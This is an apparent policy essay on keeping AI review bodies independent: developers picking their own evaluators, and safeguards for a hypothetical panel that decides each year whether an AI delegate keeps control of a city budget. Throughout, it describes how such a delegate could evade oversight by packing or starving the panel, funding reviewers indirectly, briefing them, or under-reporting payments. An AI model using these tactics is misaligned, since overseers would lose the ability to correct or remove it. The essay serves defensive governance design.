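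### Developers that choose their evaluators

When an AI developer hires an outside group to evaluate a model, it chooses who will produce evidence about its own product. This is the closest current example of a reviewed party choosing its reviewer. The evaluator usually cannot stop the developer from operating or releasing the model, so, like an inspector general, it affects the developer's position indirectly.

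OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. In October, 日本時事新聞 reported that Anthropic had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's and could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

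An evaluator that can see internal systems has less need to rely on the developer's summary, and one that can publish without permission can report bad news. Cooling-off periods may also limit the temptation to please a future employer. But under all of these measures, the developer still chooses its evaluators. It could decline to invite a critical evaluator back, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access would know this.

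Practical considerations justify giving a developer a say in which outside evaluators gain access to its unreleased models, though they do less to justify giving it the only say. Few groups have the skills to do the evaluations, and the company has to protect its security when it grants access. An evaluator with a good reputation also risks that reputation by writing a lenient report.

The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act expects providers of the most capable general-purpose models to obtain outside evaluations, with some exceptions, but the providers appoint the evaluators. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do it, so it can get a second opinion from people the developer did not choose.

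For some high-risk AI systems, the Act requires an outside body to certify that the system meets the rules. The provider may choose any body that the authorities have approved for the task, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. In that case, a public supervisory authority certifies it.

A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but lets them decide whether to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Even under that bill, a developer that disliked one auditor's findings could have hired a different auditor the following year.

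## Protecting the membership of a body that reviews an AI delegate

Suppose a city lets an AI delegate control a public budget for a year at a time. Each year a nine-person panel decides by vote whether the delegate keeps that control. This year three members favor renewal and six oppose it. The delegate has human allies, including officials who like its results, the company that sells it and contractors it pays. Changing the panel's membership can directly affect whether the delegate stays in control.

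Written rules would not make this panel completely safe. Kosař and Šipulová (2020) found in *How to Fight Court-Packing* that formal institutions are rarely enough to stop an attempt. Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed largely because senators in his own party fought it. A city's budget panel is less likely to be defended that way, because few residents could name its members. Rules can still force the delegate's allies to recruit more people or wait longer.

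### Fixed size and fixed votes

The allies could use the formula from Roosevelt's plan to add four seats, fill them with supporters, and win this year's vote. A rule fixing the panel at nine seats prevents this only if the allies cannot amend the rule on their own.

Until December 2024, a simple majority in Germany's parliament could change the basic rules of the Federal Constitutional Court. Lawmakers then moved those rules into the constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds majority (ABC News, *German lawmakers back plan to protect supreme court against meddling by authoritarians*). The protected rules cover the court's 16 seats and the judges' 12-year terms and retirement age of 68 (Reuters, *German lawmakers back reform to shield top court from political influence*, 2024).

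Hamenstädt points out in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that the lower house passed the bill three days after it voted no confidence in the chancellor. An election was approaching, and changes to a reviewing body at such a time usually deserve suspicion. But both government and opposition parties supported this one, and it took power away from every future majority.

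ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite* (2024) nevertheless called the plan half-hearted, because it left weaknesses that a hostile majority could use. For example, the plan kept the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in an ordinary law, so a simple majority could lower the threshold and then fill every vacancy by itself.

A two-thirds rule also fails against a party that wins two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz and Bukele's party did. The city could therefore require consent from someone outside the majority. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, but the increase needed the consent of the court's chief justice, which is one reason Kosař and Šipulová do not count it as court-packing. If the panel had to approve any new seats, the allies could not add them while most of its members objected.

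The panel's charter should also state how many votes a renewal takes. If five votes are enough whatever the panel's size, the allies need only two new seats, because they already have three supporters. If renewal takes a majority of all the seats, they need four new ones.

Empty seats should count in that total. Otherwise the allies could get rid of four opponents, leave their seats vacant and win by three votes to two. If all nine seats always count, the delegate needs five votes however many members are missing. Without them, its authority lapses and a human official runs the budget. The delegate then gains nothing from an empty panel, though its opponents might.

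An AI delegate has no vote on the charter, but it could draft an amendment to add seats and supply figures showing that the panel is overworked, which was Roosevelt's official reason for wanting more justices. The risk is more direct when software requires a set number of people to approve a grant of authority, because the panel's membership is then a list on a computer. A delegate with permission to edit that list could add a seat without any amendment, so only people the delegate doesn't control should have that permission.

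### Staggered terms

Even on a panel of fixed size, if many members' terms end together, whoever appoints their replacements can gain a majority at once. Nine of the 13 judges on Slovakia's Constitutional Court left in February 2019 when their terms expired. Ľalík recounts in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment (PL. ÚS 21/2014)* that the court had claimed the power to review constitutional amendments two weeks earlier, but that the fight over its future membership was already getting most of the attention.

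*Staggered terms* end at different times, so that few seats fall vacant together. With *n* seats and terms of *L* years, evenly spaced, one seat falls vacant every *L*/*n* years. Suppose the incumbent fills every vacancy, starting today, on a panel where it has no supporters. To reach a majority of *m* it must wait for *m* − 1 more vacancies, so it cannot get there before

(*m* − 1)*L*/*n* years

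With nine seats, nine-year terms and a majority of five, this gives 4 × 9/9 = 4 years. In that time the delegate would face four annual reviews, each by a panel on which the members it had chosen were a minority.

This year's delegate already has three supporters, so it needs only two more. Annual review still protects the city, because only one seat changes between reviews. If a supporter replaces an opponent whose term has ended, the vote against the delegate goes from 6-3 to 5-4, and the delegate loses its authority before the next seat becomes vacant.

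| Length of terms on a nine-member panel | Time between vacancies | Earliest majority for an incumbent with no supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 6 years | 8 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 9 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| 18 years | 2 years | 8 years |

Staggered terms offer less protection against a delegate that performs well while its allies fill the seats. After four good years, the delegate could have a friendly majority on the panel, and its conduct might then get worse. The panel should therefore review how each vacancy was filled as well as the year's accounts.

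The formula also holds only if members serve their full terms. Early departures, like those that gave Roosevelt his majority, shorten the wait, and incumbents can cause them. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson made Justice Arthur Goldberg ambassador to the United Nations and gave his seat to a close friend, Abe Fortas. In Poland, the resignation of one constitutional judge in 2017 gave the ruling party a majority on the 15-member court by letting it appoint an eighth member.

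Kosař and Šipulová call such offers golden parachutes and argue that the only safeguard is the integrity of the judge who receives one. A budget panel's charter could add other safeguards. It could bar members from working for anyone the budget funds until some years after they leave, much as Michigan limits what its commissioners may do next. If a member left early, a replacement could be chosen by lot to serve only the rest of the term. An AI delegate could still make an offer indirectly, by giving a grant to an institute that later hires the member.

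### Removal and reinstatement

If the allies can dismiss members, they do not have to wait for terms to end. They could replace two opponents a week before the vote and win five to four. For-cause protection makes those dismissals unlawful, but it helps only if the members get their seats back before the panel votes.

The European Union's responses to Hungary and Poland show how much timing matters. Hungary's judges won their case after they had left office. When Poland lowered its judges' retirement age from 70 to 65, the European Commission went to court immediately. The EU's top court suspended the law before ruling on it, and Małgorzata Gersdorf returned as president of Poland's Supreme Court.

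American officials who challenged their removal have had mixed results. An injunction kept Lisa Cook in her seat at the Federal Reserve, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* describes. The inspectors general never got their posts back. A trial court reinstated Gwynne Wilcox to the National Labor Relations Board, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold.

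*Automatic reinstatement* would make this less uncertain. A dismissed member would keep the seat and the vote until an independent tribunal found a lawful reason for removal. The member would not have to prove irreparable harm, the test the inspectors general failed. In the example, both dismissed members would still vote, and the delegate would lose six to three.

The drawback is that a corrupt member might take part in one more decision. The city could instead suspend the member and draw a substitute by lot, so the accusers could not choose the replacement. But the accusers would still benefit from a false accusation, because it would replace a known opponent with someone who might support the delegate.

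Officials can also sideline members without dismissing them. In 2017 the president of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, Julia Przyłębska, forced her vice-president to take leave for the last months of his term. She also kept three other judges off cases until their terms ended. A budget panel can prevent this by requiring all nine members to sit and not letting any chair or scheduling system leave anyone out.

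Officeholders can also push members out by withholding their pay. Bolivia's nineteenth-century president Mariano Melgarejo left the Supreme Court's judges unpaid for so long that all except the chief justice resigned. An AI delegate that controls a public budget could do the same to its reviewers by delaying payments. The panel's funding should therefore come from a separate account, with the amount fixed before each review begins.

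*Slaughter* does not prevent a city from protecting its panel members, because the ruling concerned the president's power over federal officials. A similar federal panel might lose its protection. The Congressional Research Service describes procedural rules that Congress could use instead, such as requiring a minimum attendance for any decision or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the minority party. These rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If they stopped this panel from acting, the delegate's authority would end.

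### Several selectors

If the mayor filled every vacancy, the delegate's allies would need to win over only one person. Splitting the choice among several selectors makes capture harder, but how much harder depends on how they share it. Suppose each selector has a 20 percent chance of being under the allies' control, independently of the others.

| Method | Chance that the allies can fill a majority of seats | Chance that they can block appointments |
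|---|---|---|
| One selector names all nine members | 20% | 20%, for all nine seats |
| Three selectors name three members each | 10% | 49%, for at least three seats |
| Three selectors must all approve every member | 0.8% | 49%, for all nine seats |

In the last row, the allies must control all three selectors to fill the seats, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. They need only one selector to block an appointment, and the chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Giving each selector a veto therefore makes a packed panel much less likely but an empty one more likely.

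*Through selective activism towards greater resilience* (2021) credits the Czech institutional framework with preventing the executive from packing the Constitutional Court with loyalists, as executives did in Hungary and Poland. But between 2003 and 2005, Czech President Václav Klaus severely restricted the court's work by failing to nominate judges. Slovakia's dispute over candidates in 2019 did similar damage.

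A deadline can reduce this problem if something happens automatically when it passes. Germany's 2024 reform lets one chamber of parliament fill a court seat if the responsible chamber misses its deadline. The budget panel could, after its own deadline, draw a name at random from the candidates whom no selector had rejected for a stated reason. Selectors would then have less reason to stall, though one might still prefer the draw to a compromise.

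The independence of the people involved matters more than their number. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve some of the rules for the most powerful AI systems. The governor would have appointed five members with the state Senate's consent, and legislative leaders would have appointed four. The board would have overseen AI developers, so incumbents would not have been choosing their own reviewers. But if a state used the same design to review an AI delegate in the governor's office, the governor would choose a majority of the reviewers.

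AI can also make selectors less independent than an organisation chart suggests. If all three selectors use the same model to rank applicants, a slant in that model affects every choice. The 0.8 percent figure in the table depends on the selectors making errors independently, and sharing a model makes them likely to make the same ones.

### Delayed effect

The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution is a model for delaying a change until after the next review. A law changing the pay of members of Congress cannot "take effect, until an election of Representatives shall have intervened" (GPO, *Congressional Pay Limitation*, 2017). Annenberg Classroom explains that this lets voters respond before a raise takes effect, which makes legislators more cautious about voting for one. Congress proposed the amendment along with the Bill of Rights, but it was not ratified until 1992.

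Suppose the council adds four seats to the budget panel in March, and the panel votes in June.

| Rule | Who votes in June | Votes to renew | Votes to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change applies at once | 13 members | 7 | 6 |
| Delayed effect | The original nine | 3 | 6 |

Under the delayed rule, the new members never judge this delegate, because it has already lost its authority. The original members can also consider whether the delegate helped cause the change.

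The protection covers only one decision. If the delegate had five honest supporters this year, it would win in June and face the enlarged panel a year later. Allies of a delegate with a good record could therefore pack the panel now to influence later reviews. The city could postpone changes for longer, perhaps until a different delegate holds the budget, but this would also delay useful reforms. As El Salvador's two-legislature rule showed, the delay must also apply to any attempt to abolish it.

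Somebody must be able to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court has never decided a case on the Twenty-seventh Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 1*. Eastman argues in *Congressional Compensation* that an appeals court's reasoning on standing (the right to bring a case) would seem to rule out every possible plaintiff. A city could avoid this problem by stating in its charter that any panel member or resident may sue.

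The charter should define "a change to the panel" broadly. Without changing the membership, the allies could change the result by altering the number of votes needed, the members' pay or the qualifications for a seat. Any of these changes should wait until after the next decision.

Incumbents can also fill seats before they are vacant. Ahead of Poland's 2015 election, the Civic Platform majority chose two constitutional judges for seats that would open only after the vote, which it lost. The Constitutional Tribunal later held that choice unconstitutional. The new Law and Justice majority replaced those two judges and three others whom the old majority had chosen properly. A rule against filling seats in advance would have removed Law and Justice's best excuse for replacing the judges.

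### Selection by lot

*Selection by lot* takes the final choice away from selectors and picks members at random from a pool of eligible people. Call a person captured if they would renew the delegate's authority whatever the evidence showed. If a share *p* of a large pool is captured, the chance of drawing exactly *k* captured people among *n* members is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. Adding up the cases in which captured members form a majority gives the risk to the panel.

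| Share of the pool that is captured | Captured majority on a panel of nine | Captured majority on a panel of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 27% | 23% |
| 60% | 73% | 77% |

A larger panel resembles the pool it is drawn from more closely, so adding members reduces the risk of a captured panel when less than half the pool is captured and increases it when more than half is. Enlarging the panel from nine members to 13 cuts the risk by almost two-thirds when 20 percent of the pool is captured, but only slightly when 40 percent is. Preventing capture of the pool is therefore more important than adding members.

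Drawing new members every year adds protection. Suppose the delegate deserves to lose its authority and every uncaptured member would vote to end it. With 40 percent of the pool captured and 13 members, the delegate has a 23 percent chance of surviving one review and about a 5 percent chance of surviving two in a row. A panel with nine-year terms would keep most of its captured members each year. But new members would know less about the budget and might depend more on whoever briefed them.

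That dependence can make the draw ineffective. Suppose 20 percent of the pool is captured and all 13 members rely on the same AI adviser, which favours the delegate. If the adviser sways a quarter of the uncaptured members, the share who vote to renew rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 percent on average.

| Share of uncaptured members whom the adviser sways | Average share voting to renew | Chance of a majority to renew on a panel of 13 |
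|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.7% |
| A quarter | 40% | 23% |
| Half | 60% | 77% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The draw is just as random in every row. Random selection protects the city because members' biases are usually independent, but a shared adviser gives them all the same bias. Replacing the members each year would not help if the next 13 consulted the same system.

The allies could also change who is in the pool by slanting the eligibility rules, which is equivalent to changing who may vote. To prevent this, the city could draw members from the electoral roll and train them. They would know less at the start than a panel of specialists, so they would need more time and independent help.

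### Keeping the delegate out of its own review

Most of the protections described so far are borrowed from courts and electoral bodies. An AI delegate also needs rules about its role in its own review, because it could do much of the administrative work.

The first rule would bar the delegate from choosing, screening or briefing its reviewers. The ban should cover drafting the eligibility rules, ranking applications, summarising evidence and running the panel's calendar. It should also apply to copies of the delegate and to other models from the same developer, since some AI judges favour models from their own family. This rule would be much easier to enforce than a ban on indirectly evading oversight, because an inspector would only have to establish which system did the work, not why.

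The delegate could still answer the panel's questions in writing, and all nine members and the public would receive the same answers. The panel's staff would check those answers against records the delegate cannot edit.

Even a modest check can work if the staff choose the sample. Suppose the delegate leaves 5 percent of its payments out of its report. If the staff pick 60 payments at random from the bank's records, the chance that at least one is missing from the report is

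1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the delegate supplies the sample, the staff may find nothing wrong however many payments they check.

The second rule would require a record of every contact between the delegate and a panel member or selector. The record should include who started the exchange, what each side sent and whether a person passed messages between them. Systems outside the delegate's control should store it, and the city should publish it before the vote. The record would let other members reply and would reveal whether the delegate had told different people different things, but it would not stop persuasion.

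If a delegate controls a budget, its payments should count as contact. It could fund a member's university or repair the roads in a selector's district without sending either a message. Some of these payments would be proper, so an auditor would have to compare them with what similar institutions and districts received.

These rules leave the delegate some influence over members. Members may use AI assistants in their own work, and the delegate's public reports may shape what those assistants produce. A complete ban on AI help would leave some payments unread if the budget involved more than nine people could read. The city could give members tools from different developers and have staff investigate where the tools disagreed. This would reduce the shared bias but not remove it, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

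### Accountability and repair

Together, these protections would make nine people very hard to control, which is a problem if they do the job badly. They might renew a wasteful delegate every year out of habit, or end a good one because contractors disliked losing money. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective* discusses ways to make courts more responsive without packing them, including term limits and a formal power for legislatures to override decisions.

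The override would suit a budget panel best if it worked in only one direction. The elected council could end the delegate's authority after the panel had renewed it, but could not renew it after the panel had refused. Voters could then hold the council responsible for a lenient panel, and the delegate's allies on the council could not overturn a refusal. The city might sometimes lose a good delegate this way.

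Repairing a captured body is harder, because the rules protect captured members as well as honest ones. If all nine members were captured, reformers who filled every vacancy would need four years to gain a majority, by the same formula that slows an incumbent. In the meantime, for-cause protection could keep the captured members in their seats.

Kosař and Šipulová would allow a new majority to respond to earlier court-packing if the response is proportionate. If the delegate's allies had unlawfully filled two seats, the city could reopen those two but not the other seven. Poland's Law and Justice party failed this test by taking five seats in response to two improper appointments. Kosař and Šipulová add in *Court-Unpacking* that not every irregularity in choosing judges amounts to court-packing, so a minor mistake in one appointment would not justify removing the whole panel. An outside court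 would have to decide which seats the allies had taken unlawfully, since either side might exaggerate.

Unlike Hungary, the city could also let the delegate's authority lapse, put a human official in charge of the budget and rebuild the panel before granting authority again. A country needs a government while it repairs its courts, but a city can manage without its AI delegate as long as officials still know how to run the budget. The city would therefore have to keep enough trained staff and access to the accounts.

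International bodies long regarded judicial councils, which give judges a role in choosing other judges, as a sufficient safeguard against political control. In *Under Pressure*, Sipulova and Kosar argue that cases such as the removals of Baka in Hungary and Gersdorf in Poland cast doubt on this view. Governments used retirement rules and constitutional amendments to get around those safeguards.

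A body whose members choose their own successors avoids outside control but may become insular. Under a design that Anthropic announced in 2023, a trust gains the power over time to elect a majority of the company's board, and the trustees choose new trustees. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Shareholders could use this power to correct a bad trust or to weaken one that restrains the company.

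The city could divide the work of selecting members so that nobody controls all of it. One office could maintain the pool, another could draw names in public, and the selectors could reject a limited number of names but not add any, as party leaders do in California. The delegate's allies would then have to influence several offices at once, and residents could watch the draw. Adding another body above the selectors wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to choose its members too.

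### Protections and their gaps

| Protection | Levers it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size that the allies cannot amend alone | Number of seats | Allies with a large enough majority can still amend it |
| Majority of all nine seats, or the authority lapses | Removal that leaves seats empty; lowering the votes needed | Opponents can end the authority by keeping seats vacant |
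| Staggered nine-year terms | Sudden control through vacancies | An incumbent that performs well can wait four years; members may leave early |
| For-cause protection with automatic reinstatement | Removal | Job offers; a corrupt member may vote once more |
| Several selectors, each able to block | Changing or capturing one selector | Deadlock; all of them may use the same screening system |
| Delayed effect | Any formal change made just before a review | Covers only the next decision; needs someone with the right to sue |
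| Selection by lot | Control over the choice of members | A captured pool; a shared AI adviser |
| Ban on the delegate and related models choosing, screening or briefing reviewers | Covert influence over selectors; control of information | Unrelated models with similar biases; members' own AI assistants |
| Published records of contact, including payments | None directly, but exposes attempts to use the others | Favours that look like ordinary spending |
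| Separate funding and direct access to records | Cuts to the panel's money or information | Whoever sets the funding can still reduce it for later years |
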